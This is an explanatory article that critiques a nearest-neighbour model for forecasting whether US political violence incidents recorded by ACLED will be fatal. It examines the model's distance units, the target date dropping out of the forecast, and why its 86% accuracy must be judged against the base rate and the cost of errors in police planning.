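# Nearest-neighbour forecasts of fatal political violence and their use in police planning

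## What is being forecast, and from what records?

A nearest-neighbour forecast predicts the outcome of a future event from the recorded events closest to it in place and time. Statisticians have classified new cases by their similarity to old ones since the 1950s, and criminologists and students of war have long asked whether violence in one place makes violence nearby more likely. In *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States*, Pakalapati and Davis (2025) applied the method to American political violence. They proposed a model that police could use to predict whether an incident will be fatal, meaning that at least one person dies in it.

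In their example, a police department expects a demonstration that may turn violent. It knows the place and date and wants to know whether anyone will die. The model finds the past incidents nearest to that place and date and returns the majority outcome among them. It contains no theory of why people turn violent. Pakalapati's earlier master's thesis, *Spatio-temporal analysis of political violence in the United States and India* (2025), examines an existing theoretical model, borrowed from epidemiology, of public outrage growing into public violence. In that model, if one of the main groups settles at a stable level, the number of violent actors has to fall to zero, which years of data from both countries contradict. A nearest-neighbour model avoids that kind of failure because it assumes only that events close together tend to end alike, but it depends entirely on the records.

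A police plan for a day of protest sets how many officers work, where they patrol, whether ambulances stand by and what tactics officers use towards the crowd. A warning that someone may die is most directly useful for planning medical cover. How it should affect tactics is less clear, because a gunman, a driver who rams a march and an officer who uses too much force call for different precautions, and a forecast of deaths alone does not distinguish them.

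### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

An occurrence forecast gives the chance that an incident will happen at a certain place and time. A fatality forecast takes the incident as given and asks whether anyone will die in it. A death-count forecast gives the number of dead. Pakalapati and Davis built a model for fatality forecasts. Simple arithmetic connects it to the other two:

P(fatal incident) = P(incident) × P(death | incident)

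The last term is the chance that an incident is fatal if it happens. Multiplying the result by the average number of deaths per fatal incident gives the expected number of deaths.

A police planner preparing for a demonstration needs to know both whether it will turn violent and what to expect if it does. The model's records contain only incidents of political violence, not demonstrations that stayed peaceful, so its forecast applies only if violence occurs. The planner still needs an estimate of how likely that is.

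About 11% of the incidents in the paper's data were fatal. This is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome in question. A rough calculation shows that the chance of a fatal incident at a planned march is much lower. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (2021) counted more than 10,330 demonstrations in 2020 linked to the Black Lives Matter movement, which protests against police killings of Black people, and found no violent or destructive activity in 94% of them. If a planned march has a 6% chance of turning violent, and 11% of violent incidents are fatal, the chance of a fatal incident is about 0.7%, or one in 150. Even this is probably too high for a march, because the 11% comes from data that also include mass shootings and other armed attacks.

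### From news reports to event data

The paper's data come from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), a US-based non-profit that records political violence and demonstrations around the world. Each week its researchers turn news and other reports into event data, with one row per incident giving the date, place, actors, type of event, number of reported deaths and a short note. For the United States they review more than 2,800 sources, according to *United States* (2023), ACLED's guide to its American coverage. Most events come from state and local outlets, so the data will usually omit incidents that those outlets don't report.

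ACLED's full coverage of the United States began only in 2020, after a three-month pilot in 2019 whose data it has not released. Pakalapati and Davis's data cover too short a period to test their starting premise that political violence in the country has risen dramatically over the last decade.

Every count based on ACLED data depends on how ACLED defines an event. It defines one as an interaction between particular actors at one place on one day. If a newspaper reports five demonstrations on the same theme within a few blocks of each other in Atlanta, ACLED normally records them as one event, because another paper might have written only that "demonstrations happened". It records a protest held every day for a week as seven events.

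In nearly every American city, ACLED gives all events the same central point, even though each row carries a latitude and longitude to four decimal places, which would be enough to pick out a building. In its US coding decisions, ACLED (2023) lists only five cities that it divides further: Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Portland and Washington, DC. Two incidents at opposite ends of Houston are therefore zero kilometres apart in the data. A model that ranks past events by distance cannot separate them, and a police department could not use it to choose between two Houston neighbourhoods when assigning patrols.

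Place-based forecasting estimates where and when incidents will occur, while person-based forecasting tries to identify individuals likely to commit or suffer violence. ACLED's data are suited to place-based forecasting because they omit identifying information about participants, except in rare cases involving public figures.

### What counts as political violence

ACLED counts violence as political when a group uses force to reach a political goal or from a political motive. In the United States, this includes violence by militias, violent mobs and extremist groups, hate crimes by groups or their members, and some killings by police. ACLED excludes violence from personal or purely criminal motives, domestic violence, and threats.

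ACLED includes a mass shooting with three or more victims if the attacker meant to terrorise a population or a particular group. The attack on 3 August 2019 in which a white nationalist killed 22 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, would qualify. The shooting in Dayton, Ohio, the next day killed nine people but would not qualify, because the motive remained uncertain and one victim was the gunman's sister. ACLED usually focuses on groups, but it created a "Sole Perpetrator" category for the United States because many of the deadliest attackers there act alone. It counts a lone attacker's hate crime only if the crime is a public mass attack.

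For killings by police the test is legality. ACLED omits what it considers standard enforcement and includes only force that falls explicitly outside legal limits, "however unfair the existing constraints on police behavior may be", as ACLED puts it. In practice three situations qualify:

- The person was not committing a crime. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot Breonna Taylor in her own apartment during a no-knock search.
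- The person was, or seemed to be, committing a crime but was visibly unarmed. George Floyd died in Minneapolis with an officer's knee on his neck.
- Police were pursuing a suspect who, on later evidence, posed no risk. An officer in Vallejo, California, shot Sean Monterrosa, who was kneeling with a hammer in his pocket.

The rule probably excludes many deaths. Police killed at least 1,314 people in the United States in 2025, according to Campaign Zero's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026). Coders working from news reports must also judge whether officers stayed within the law, often before any court has done so. A shooting they consider lawful may never enter the data as a fatal event, which is a problem for a department that wants to know whether its own operation might end in a death.

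Pakalapati and Davis depart from ACLED's scheme in one respect, by counting violent demonstrations as political violence. ACLED's codebook groups them with peaceful protests, under demonstrations. A demonstration can count as violent even if nobody is hurt. Looting, vandalism, a burning barricade or pulling down a statue is enough, though graffiti on a statue is not. Including these events makes sense for a planner worried about a demonstration, but it almost certainly lowers the base rate of fatal incidents because rioters, as ACLED notes, seldom use guns or knives. ACLED's own "political violence" category for the same years would give a different set of incidents, probably with a larger share of fatal ones.

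Other researchers define political violence differently, so a base rate from one collection does not apply to another. Kleinfeld and Berkowitz (2026), in *Political Violence in the U.S.*, include threats and intimidation. *Good News on Political Violence* (Kleinfeld, 2026) reports that after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in 2025, threats and harassment against local officials fell to the lowest level since a Princeton University project began tracking them. ACLED's data would not show that fall. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) has a narrower scope, extremist and grievance-based violence, and counts 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, with 50 people killed.

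### How a death enters the record

ACLED sets no minimum number of deaths for an event to count. It takes death counts from its sources and does not verify them independently. ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023) explains how coders choose the figure. Where reports disagree, coders enter the lowest number. Where a report mentions deaths without giving a number, they enter 3 or 10, depending on the scale of the event. Where a report does not mention deaths, or mentions only "casualties", they enter 0. They correct the figure up or down if better information arrives later.

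The choice between 3 and 10 does not affect a model that predicts only whether an incident is fatal, but the default to 0 can, because it records an unknown outcome as non-fatal. For example, a fatal incident can be mislabelled if a victim dies in hospital after reporters have stopped covering it. Such errors are probably rarer in the United States than in a war zone, since American media seldom ignore a political killing. But fatal incidents are scarce, so a few errors can hide a large share of them. If one incident in a hundred were wrongly recorded as having no deaths, the true base rate would be 12% instead of the recorded 11%, and the data would be missing one fatal incident in twelve.

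The death count also does not usually show who died. ACLED does not divide deaths between the sides, and it includes a suicide bomber's own death in the total. A riot gets the same label whether police kill a demonstrator or a demonstrator kills an officer. ACLED urges extreme caution with death figures from any source and calls them "the most biased and least accurate part of any conflict report".

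### The record from 2020 to 2024

The paper's data run from the start of 2020 to about 1 August 2024. In roughly 89% of the incidents nobody died. The number of deaths per incident ranged from 0 to 22, with a mean of 0.184. Dividing that mean by the share of incidents that were fatal, about 11%, gives about 1.7 deaths per fatal incident, so most fatal incidents probably killed one person and a handful were much larger attacks. This is one reason to separate forecasts of whether anyone will die from forecasts of how many will die. A model could be quite good at identifying fatal incidents even if the data contain almost no information for distinguishing a single killing from a massacre.

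The incidents are heavily clustered. Only 393 counties had any, and 87% of counties in the continental United States had none. Multnomah County in Oregon, which contains most of Portland, had 167. Part of that total probably reflects how ACLED counts incidents. Portland had months of nightly protests in 2020, and ACLED records each violent night as a new event and divides the city into seven districts. For a county with no incidents, the nearest recorded incident is in another county and may be far away.

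Pakalapati and Davis tested the model by splitting the incidents by date. Those from 2020 to 2022 were the training data, from which the model draws its answers. Those from 2023 and 2024 were the test data, held back to check the model's answers against what had happened. A split by date is closer to real use than a random one, because a planner never has records from the future. The test is still slightly easier than real use, because ACLED keeps correcting old entries. The 2022 records that a researcher downloads in 2024 are likely to be cleaner than those a police department would have had at the time.

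The training years were also unusual. The pandemic, the protests over George Floyd's death and a disputed election all fell in 2020, and ACLED recorded more than 22,900 events of all kinds in the United States that year, most of them peaceful. Based on ACLED's percentages, about 600 of that year's Black Lives Matter demonstrations involved violence or destruction.

Conditions have changed again since the test data end. Demonstrations rose by about 77% in 2025, to their highest number since 2020, according to ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* for January 2026. In January 2026, immigration officers shot dead two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during a large deportation operation in Minnesota. Demonstrators and officers then clashed physically in up to 30% of demonstrations, more than ten times the average for pro-immigration protests since President Trump's second term began,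 according to ACLED. A department planning for a protest of that kind would be asking about deaths caused by federal officers, and ACLED uses its legality test to decide which of those deaths to include. The paper's most recent incidents would also be well over a year old.

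## How does the nearest-neighbour model work?

The model uses only three facts about each past incident: its date, its coordinates and whether anyone died. It ignores the other columns in ACLED's data, such as the actors and the type of event. The procedure in *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States* has six steps:

1. Label each incident 1 if at least one person died and 0 if nobody did.
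2. Put the incidents from 2020 to 2022 in the training set and those from 2023 and 2024 in the test set.
3. For one test incident, compute the space-time distance to every training incident. This is the number of days between the two incidents plus the geographic distance between them.
4. Pick out the k training incidents with the smallest space-time distance.
5. Forecast the label that most of those k incidents have, and check it against what happened.
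6. Do the same for every test incident, and repeat the whole exercise for each odd k from 1 to 31.

The label discards the number of dead, so a brawl that killed one person and a massacre count the same.

An odd k rules out a tied vote, since there are only two labels. The sixteen values of k give sixteen versions of the model, with different strengths. At k = 1 the forecast copies a single past incident, so one miscoded record can produce a false forecast. At k = 31 a single error hardly matters, but the model has to use more distant and older incidents to find enough neighbours. It also forecasts a death only if at least 16 of the 31 incidents were fatal, while an average group of 31 in these data contains three or four fatal incidents. The reported accuracy was about 85–86%, which means little without a comparison with the base rate.

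### A worked example with k = 3

Suppose the police in Portland, Oregon, want a forecast for an event planned for 15 January 2023. The five past incidents below are fictional, but the intervals and the straight-line distances between the cities are real. The Portland incidents all happened at the site of the planned event.

| Past incident | Days earlier | Distance away | Space-time distance in km | Space-time distance in miles | Anyone killed? |
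|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, 1 June 2022 | 228 | 0 | 228 | 228 | No |
| Seattle, 15 December 2022 | 31 | 233 km (145 miles) | 264 | 176 | Yes |
| Portland, 1 September 2021 | 501 | 0 | 501 | 501 | No |
| Spokane, 1 November 2022 | 75 | 467 km (290 miles) | 542 | 365 | Yes |
| Portland, 15 August 2020 | 883 | 0 | 883 | 883 | No |

If the model uses kilometres, the three nearest incidents are Portland in June 2022, Seattle, and Portland in September 2021. Two of the three were not fatal, so the model forecasts no deaths. If it uses miles, with the same records and the same question, Spokane moves ahead of the September 2021 Portland incident. Two of the three nearest incidents were then fatal, so the model forecasts a death.

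### What adding days to distance implies

If the distance is in kilometres, the sum treats one day as equal to one kilometre. Any formula that combines time and space needs a rate for converting one into the other, but the one-to-one rate comes from the choice of units, not from evidence about violence. In kilometres, a year counts as about the distance from Dallas to Houston, so for a march in Dallas, a riot in Houston last week and a riot in Dallas a year ago would be almost equally near. In miles, a year counts as slightly more than the distance from Los Angeles to San Francisco, so time has more weight.

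More extreme units of distance would change which incidents the model picks. If distance were measured in metres, a day would count for so little that the model would pick the geographically closest incidents, however old they were. If it were measured in thousands of kilometres, the model would pick the latest few incidents almost anywhere in the country, and nearly every city would get the same forecast.

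Pakalapati and Davis do not state their unit of distance. Miles seem more likely, because they give the area of the United States as 3,706,269, which fits square miles. Their tools include Wolfram Research's *GeoDistance*, a function that measures the shortest path between two points over the Earth's surface. Unless the programmer chooses a unit, the function follows a general setting, which can be imperial or metric. According to Wolfram Research's *$UnitSystem* (2014), the software chooses that setting at the start of each session based on the computer's location, so the same code could find different neighbours in Massachusetts and in India. Anyone reproducing the result would have to try both units or ask Pakalapati and Davis.

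With either unit, recent incidents across a wide area count as nearer than old local ones. For a target in Portland at any time in 2023, for example, a Seattle incident of 15 December 2022 counts as nearer than a Portland incident of 15 August 2020. Seattle is about 233 km away, but the Seattle incident is 852 days more recent, so it is nearer by about 619.

The Seattle incident also counts as nearer than the Portland incident for a target in any other city. No place is more than 233 km closer to Portland than to Seattle, and that difference is too small to offset the 852 days between the incidents. So at k = 1, the Portland incident can never determine a forecast anywhere. At higher k, it stops affecting forecasts once k later incidents outrank it in the same way.

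When two incidents share a location, the later one always ranks ahead of the earlier one. ACLED gives Houston a single central point, so at k = 31 only the last 31 training incidents in Houston can ever affect a forecast, ties aside. Portland's long run of violent nights in 2020 probably has very little influence on the forecasts for 2023 and 2024, even for Portland. This discounting of 2020 follows from the arithmetic. It could be defended, since 2020 was an unusual year, but a modeller who wanted it would do better to decide that openly.

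### Why the target date drops out

The formula has a more serious consequence. The derivation that follows is this reference's own, not the paper's.

Let T be the date of the target, t the date of a training incident and d the distance between their locations. Every training incident happened before 2023 and every target falls in 2023 or later, so the number of days between them is always T − t. The space-time distance is therefore

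D = T − t + d

Now compare two training incidents, A and B, as neighbours of the same target:

D(A) − D(B) = (T − t(A) + d(A)) − (T − t(B) + d(B)) = t(B) − t(A) + d(A) − d(B)

The target date T does not affect the order of the candidates, because a later date adds the same number of days to every candidate's distance. The k nearest incidents and their majority label are therefore the same for 1 January 2023 as for 1 July 2024.

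In the worked example, moving the target from January 2023 to January 2024 adds 365 to every figure in both distance columns, so the three nearest neighbours stay the same. Although the model takes the date as an input, in the test it gives each place in the United States a single forecast, fatal or non-fatal, that holds for all 19 months.

This limits the model's accuracy. It cannot distinguish an election week from a quiet one. If Houston had one fatal and one non-fatal incident in the test period, the model would get one of them wrong, whatever the value of k.

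The same cancellation would occur in police planning, because when a planner asks for a forecast, all the records are in the past and all the dates of interest are in the future. A city that wanted to know which of two weekends would be safer for a rally would get the same answer for both. The forecast could change only when new incidents entered the records. At k = 1, one new killing could change the forecast for a whole city to "fatal", and the forecast would stay that way until a later incident, in that city or close enough to it, replaced the killing as the nearest neighbour.

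The dates of the training incidents still affect their ranking, so recent incidents count for more than old ones. The date of the event being forecast has no effect.

### What the general theory promises

Nearest-neighbour methods are popular partly because mathematicians have proved strong results about them. Suppose an incident at a given place and date has a 20% chance of being fatal. Someone who knew that chance exactly would forecast "no deaths" every time and be wrong 20% of the time, which is the lowest error rate possible for any rule that uses only the place and date.

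A model with k = 1 copies the label of the nearest past incident. If a new incident has a 20% chance of being fatal, a past incident in nearly identical circumstances had the same chance. The forecast is wrong when one of the two is fatal and the other is not, which happens with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart generalised this in 1967. If R is the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve, then as the number of records grows, the error rate of the one-neighbour rule approaches a limit of at most 2R(1 − R), which is never more than twice R.

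Using more neighbours reduces the error further. In the 20% example, a forecast from three neighbours would be wrong about 26% of the time. Lecture notes from Ohio State University include a proof that, with unlimited data, the error never rises as k increases. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, state that to reach the lowest possible error rate, k must grow with the number of records but shrink towards zero as a share of them. In this example, a large k gets close to the minimum error of 20% by almost never forecasting a death, which is of little use to a planner who needs warnings.

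These guarantees assume that the past cases and the new case are independent draws from the same source. Political violence fits this assumption poorly, since one night's riot often leads to the next. The proofs also require the nearest neighbours to get ever closer to the target as records accumulate. They cannot do so here, because a target in July 2024 falls at least 18 months after every training incident, and adding more records from 2020 to 2022 would not shorten that gap. The theory could still apply if the chance of death depended only on place, but otherwise it gives no assurance about this model.

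Chen and Shah (2018) warn in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* that, although the method makes few assumptions about the data, the user still has to choose what "near" means, and a poor choice can make prediction impossible.

### Which repairs would help

The easiest change would be a rolling training window. Before each forecast, the model would take in every incident recorded up to that day, and perhaps drop those older than two or three years. The target date would still cancel out of each ranking, but the list of candidates would change over time, so a killing in May could affect a forecast for June. The test would also be closer to police practice, since no department would rely on records that stopped 18 months ago. The change would not help a planner choose between two future dates, because both forecasts would use the same records, those available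 on the day of planning.

A fitted exchange rate would deal with the units. In *Space-Time Covariance Models on Networks with An Application on Streams* (2020), the space-time distance is

D = d/α + u/β

where u is the time between two observations, and α and β are scaling parameters that make distance and time comparable. A switch from kilometres to miles would then only change the value of α. To choose the rate, a modeller could train on incidents up to the middle of 2022, try a range of values on the second half of that year, and keep the best one for a single test on 2023 and 2024. This would probably improve the choice of neighbours. It would not bring back the target date, which still adds the same amount, T/β, to every candidate.

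Other ways of combining space and time make the forecast date matter, though not always sensibly. *Stochastic Local Interaction Model with Sparse Precision Matrix for Space-Time Interpolation* (2019) describes a Euclidean version, which combines the gaps in space and time like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, with a parameter for the weight of time. Suppose one day again equals one kilometre, and compare a Portland incident of 1 October 2022 with the Seattle incident of 15 December. For a Portland target, the Portland incident is nearer until early November 2023, and the Seattle incident is nearer after that. The forecast could change at that point even if nothing had happened in either city, because squaring makes the 75-day difference in the incidents' ages weigh more as both get older. That difference ought to matter less when both incidents are long past.

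The same work describes a cylindrical neighbourhood, which limits distance and time separately. Here it would contain every incident within, say, 100 km and 90 days of the target. A police analyst could explain this rule easily, and it would not need an exchange rate between kilometres and days. But it only works with a rolling window, because if the training data end in December 2022, a 90-day limit leaves no neighbours for any target after March 2023.

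Seasonal terms would let the model distinguish between future dates. For example, the distance could increase by 2 for each day of difference in time of year. Suppose the target is in Portland on 15 August 2023. A Portland incident on 15 July 2022 is 396 days older than the target and 31 days away in time of year, so its distance is 458. One on 15 December 2022 is only 243 days older but 122 days away in time of year, so its distance is 487. The July incident is therefore nearer, even though the December one is more recent. For a target in January, the December incident would be nearer.

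*Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conflict Occurrence and Fatalities in Ethiopia* (2025) uses a fuller statistical model, which handles dates with separate terms for the season and the year and lets the spatial pattern change over time. It also includes the type of event, the actors and the size of the local population, all of which the American model leaves out. But the Ethiopian records run from 1997 to 2024, while the three American training years contain only one presidential election and three summers, one of them the summer of the George Floyd protests. With so little data, a seasonal term could easily reflect the events of 2020 rather than a yearly pattern.

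Weighted votes would let the nearest incident count for more than the thirty-first. This makes a large k less risky, because distant incidents can no longer outweigh close ones by numbers alone. The choice of weights determines whether the target date affects the result. If each vote shrinks by a fixed percentage for every extra unit of distance, a later target date shrinks all the votes in the same proportion, and the result stays the same. If each vote is one divided by the distance, the date does have an effect. In the worked example in kilometres, the nearest incident has 2.2 times the weight of the third nearest, but for a target 500 days later the ratio falls to about 1.4. It seems reasonable that the votes become more equal for later dates, but no weighting of this kind could identify a dangerous weekend.

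A rolling window and a fitted exchange rate seem the most worthwhile of these repairs, since both take little effort and correct clear faults. But the model would give a planner a good reason to prefer one date to another only if it included a seasonal term or other information about the target date, such as a nearby election or an announced counter-protest.

### An earlier use in the Philippines

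*Classification of Terrorist Group Events in the Philippines* (Hill, Miller and Mabrey, 2010) had already applied the method to political violence, but to identify who had carried out an attack rather than to predict whether anyone would die. Its data listed 2,356 attacks between January 2003 and June 2009, of which 827 had no group on record as responsible. If one group had carried out most of the nearest attacks with a known culprit, the model assigned the unattributed attack to that group.

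They tried different sets of variables and got the best results from longitude and latitude alone. The model worked best with 10 or 11 neighbours, and they used 10. Their software also gave closer attacks more weight, which is one of the repairs described above.

The model named the right group in more than 90% of the 1,253 attacks with a known group and location, but this overstates its accuracy because the model had drawn on the same attacks. A fairer test split the data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. The model was then right about 87.5% of the time. The communist New People's Army had carried out 67% of these attacks, so an analyst who always blamed it would have been right 67% of the time, about 20 percentage points less than the model.

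On the data it had already seen, the model identified nearly 99% of the New People's Army's attacks and 90% of the Abu Sayyaf Group's, but only 11 of the 55 attacks (20%) by smaller groups. Nearest-neighbour voting tends to miss rare categories, such as fatal incidents in the American data, because they seldom form a majority among an incident's nearest neighbours.

Location was a good predictor of which group carried out an attack in the Philippines because each group attacked mainly in certain areas, although some of those areas overlapped. There is less reason to expect location to predict deaths as well, since a city can have a fatal shooting and a harmless scuffle in the same month. The Philippine test also split the data randomly, so the model could use later attacks to classify earlier ones. That is fine for an investigator reviewing unsolved cases, but it provides little evidence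 of how well the model forecasts.

Hill and colleagues warned that most nearest-neighbour programs use variables in their raw units, and that each added variable needs its own scale. Irrelevant or overlapping variables make the problem worse, because every variable counts towards the distance whether or not it helps. Hill and colleagues mostly avoided the problem because they used only longitude and latitude. They treated degrees as coordinates on a flat grid, which is a fair approximation in a country near the equator. In Oregon, a degree of longitude covers only about 70% as much ground as a degree of latitude, so true geographic distance, which the American model uses, is the better choice there. But the American model also includes time, which is measured in different units from distance, so the scaling problem fully applies to it.

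### The merits of the method

The method's main advantage is that a police officer can understand it. The forecast comes from a short list of real incidents, each with a date, a place and a written note in ACLED's data. A commander who receives a warning can read the notes and judge whether those incidents resemble the planned event. The commander might think about rooftops and ambulances if the fatal neighbours were all attacks by lone gunmen, or about the department's own tactics if they were all killings by police.

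The same list can reveal a badly chosen distance measure. Chen and Shah recommend looking at the neighbours behind wrong predictions for clues to a better one. In the worked example, an officer in Portland would quickly notice that the forecast in miles used incidents in Seattle and Spokane but left out two earlier ones in Portland. A similar fault could go unnoticed for years in a model that combined hundreds of variables.

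The model is also easy to keep up to date, which Pakalapati and Davis count in its favour. An analyst only has to add a row for each new incident and can use it in the next forecast. There are no coefficients to re-estimate, and a small department could run the whole calculation in a spreadsheet. Regular updates matter because, with the current formula, only new records can change the forecast for a given place, so a department that stopped adding them would get the same forecast there for every future date.

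## Does 86 per cent accuracy show that the model can forecast deaths?

In *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States*, the model labelled about 85% of the test incidents correctly at k = 9 and about 86% at k = 17. Larger values of k improved accuracy little. Always predicting "no deaths", regardless of place or date, would have been correct for about 89% of all the incidents from 2020 to 2024.

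The comparison is not exact, because the 86% comes from the test incidents of 2023 and 2024, while the 89% covers the whole period. If more than 14% of the test incidents were fatal, the model beat the constant rule. Pakalapati and Davis do not give the fatal share for those 19 months, and it cannot be calculated from ACLED's public summary file. That file gives events and deaths for each country and month, so ten deaths could mean ten fatal incidents or one massacre. It also leaves out violent demonstrations, which the paper includes. Anyone with the paper's dataset could settle the question by counting the test incidents with at least one death.

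A share above 14% is quite possible. The riots of 2020 probably lowered the average for the whole period, and other collections of American violence have higher shares. *Predicting terrorist attacks in the United States using localized news data* (Krieg, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used 229 attacks from the Global Terrorism Database for 2015 to 2018, of which 19.1% killed someone. An accuracy of 86% would have beaten the constant rule on those attacks, because the rule would have been right only 81% of the time.

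### The tornado forecasts of 1884

Weather forecasters met the same problem in the nineteenth century. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts, and 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were right. Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair* that it took a critic, G. K. Gilbert, only two months to find a "serious fallacy" in this figure. Finley had treated the two forecasts as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases.

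Finley's forecasts were still informative. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists 28 correct tornado warnings, 72 false alarms and 23 tornadoes without a warning. A tornado occurred in 1.8% of all cases but in 28% of the cases where Finley forecast one. A warning therefore meant that a tornado was about fifteen times as likely as usual, which would have been useful to people who could take shelter.

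So the nearest-neighbour model's warnings could be useful even if it did worse than the constant rule. To find out, one would need to know how many warnings it gave and how many were right.

### Why accuracy would level off

The table shows how often a majority of the k neighbours would be fatal, and so trigger an alarm, if the neighbours' outcomes were independent. One column uses the average fatal share in the data, 11%, and the other uses 30%, to represent an unusually dangerous area.

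| k | Fatal neighbours needed | Chance of an alarm if 11% of incidents are fatal | Chance of an alarm if 30% are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% | 30% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.14% | 10% |
| 17 | 9 | 0.0025% | 4% |
| 31 | 16 | almost 0% | 1% |

With 31 neighbours, an area almost three times as deadly as the average would trigger an alarm about one time in a hundred. Real outcomes are not independent, so a local run of killings could trigger more alarms than the table implies. But a large k brings in more distant and older neighbours, which usually move the fatal share back towards the average.

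Once a model has stopped giving alarms, raising k no longer changes its accuracy, which stays at the share of test incidents that were not fatal. Accuracy would level off at 86% if the model almost never forecast a death and about 14% of the test incidents were fatal. This is an inference, since Pakalapati and Davis do not report the number of alarms. The plateau could have other explanations, such as the model giving the same alarms for a few cities at every large k.

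Picking k by its accuracy favours models that rarely forecast deaths, because fewer alarms usually mean fewer errors when deaths are rare. Research on war has found the same problem. According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), a model tuned to minimise error is unlikely to forecast the outbreak of a conflict, because the reward for a correct forecast is too small. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) describes a prominent approach that detects well under half of armed conflicts and whose overall score mostly reflects how rare conflict is.

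### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each forecast whether the same 1,000 violent incidents will be fatal, and 110 of them are. Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that are right. Precision is the share of incidents forecast as fatal that are fatal, and recall is the share of fatal incidents that the model forecast as fatal.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, with an alarm (hits) | 10 | 55 |
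| Fatal, without an alarm (misses) | 100 | 55 |
| Not fatal, with an alarm (false alarms) | 40 | 85 |
| Not fatal, without an alarm | 850 | 805 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Precision | 20% | 39% |
| Recall | 9% | 50% |

The accuracy is the same because of a simple identity:

accuracy = share of incidents not fatal + (hits − false alarms) / all incidents

Both models have 30 more false alarms than hits, which lowers accuracy from the constant rule's 89% to 86%. The identity also shows that a model beats the constant rule only if it has more hits than false alarms, which means a precision above 50%. Finley's precision was 28%, so his forecasts, though useful, were less accurate than a rule that never gave a warning. If the fatal share in the 2023–2024 test was close to 11%, the nearest-neighbour model must have given some alarms, most of them wrong.

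Model A would be of very little use to a police commander. An alarm is somewhat informative, since it means a 20% chance of a death, against 11% for the average violent incident. But without an alarm the chance is still 10.5%, and a commander who sent the ambulances home whenever there was no alarm would be without them at 100 of the 110 fatal incidents.

Model B could help decide where to station scarce ambulances. When it raises an alarm, the chance of a death is 39%, and its alarms cover half of the fatal incidents. Without an alarm, the chance is 6.4%, which is too high to count as an all-clear.

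The planned march in the earlier example had a 6% chance of turning violent. Even if Model B raised an alarm for it, the chance of a fatal incident would be only about 2.4%.

A forecast much less accurate than either model can still be useful. In *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman forecast where communal, criminal and extrajudicial violence would occur in Liberia in 2012, before they collected that year's data. Their model caught up to 88% of the violence but raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was only 33 to 50%. Peacekeepers who could easily visit many communities might prefer it to a model that was right 86% of the time but missed nearly all the violence. If they had only a few patrols to send, they would probably find that it flagged too many communities.

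### What each kind of error costs

Accuracy treats a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sets out what should replace that assumption. Let C be the cost of acting on an alarm and L the loss if nobody acts and the event happens. If a model's probabilities are reliable, the best policy is to act whenever the probability is at least C/L. A majority vote acts only when the probability, measured by the share of fatal neighbours, is above one half, which makes sense only if C is half of L. The cost of keeping an ambulance crew on standby is far less than half the loss from a preventable death, so the threshold for doing so should be far below one half.

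Doctors can choose a threshold by deciding how many unnecessary treatments they would accept for each necessary one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of surgery for ovarian tumours. Surgeons often choose the more extensive operation if the chance of cancer is at least 10%, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. At a threshold of 5% they would accept up to 19, and at 40% up to three for every two necessary operations. Clinicians from different countries, who know the stakes well, proposed thresholds anywhere between 5% and 40%.

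Police would need several thresholds, because they can respond to a warning in different ways. Putting an ambulance on standby does almost no harm if nothing happens, so a low threshold makes sense. Sending armed officers to a peaceful march would need a much higher threshold, because it is expensive, may frighten people away and may even provoke the predicted violence.

Net benefit, a measure from medicine, is the number of hits minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted according to the chosen threshold. Nine false alarms cancel one hit at a threshold of 10%, as do three at 25% and one at 50%. The table shows the net benefit of the two models and of two policies that need no model.

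| Net benefit per 1,000 violent incidents, in hits | 10% threshold | 25% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.6 | −3.3 | −30 |
| Model B | 45.6 | 26.7 | −30 |
| Always prepare for a death | 11.1 | −186.7 | −780 |
| Never prepare for a death | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the 50% threshold the ranking is the same as for accuracy: the two models tie, and both do worse than never preparing. At 10%, Model B is clearly the best choice, and Model A is worse than sending an ambulance to every violent incident. A model with 86% accuracy can therefore be worth buying or be worse than having no model. The idea of judging forecasts by their practical value is almost as old as Finley's forecasts. According to Murphy, the philosopher C. S. Peirce published a formula for the average profit per forecast in November 1884.

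A warning is also worth less if the response often fails, so the cost formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) includes the effectiveness of the preventive measure. Suppose a 10% threshold would be right for sending an ambulance that always saved the victim. If it saved only one victim in three, the threshold should rise to 30%, because the benefit would be a third as large and the cost would be the same.

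*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) argues that, in fields such as banking supervision and reliability engineering, failing to forecast an event does more harm when the event is rare, with the harm rising roughly in inverse proportion to the event's frequency. This seems doubtful as a general rule for killings, because a victim's death is as great a loss in a violent year as in a quiet one. It is more plausible for assassinations, which can shake a country partly because they are rare.

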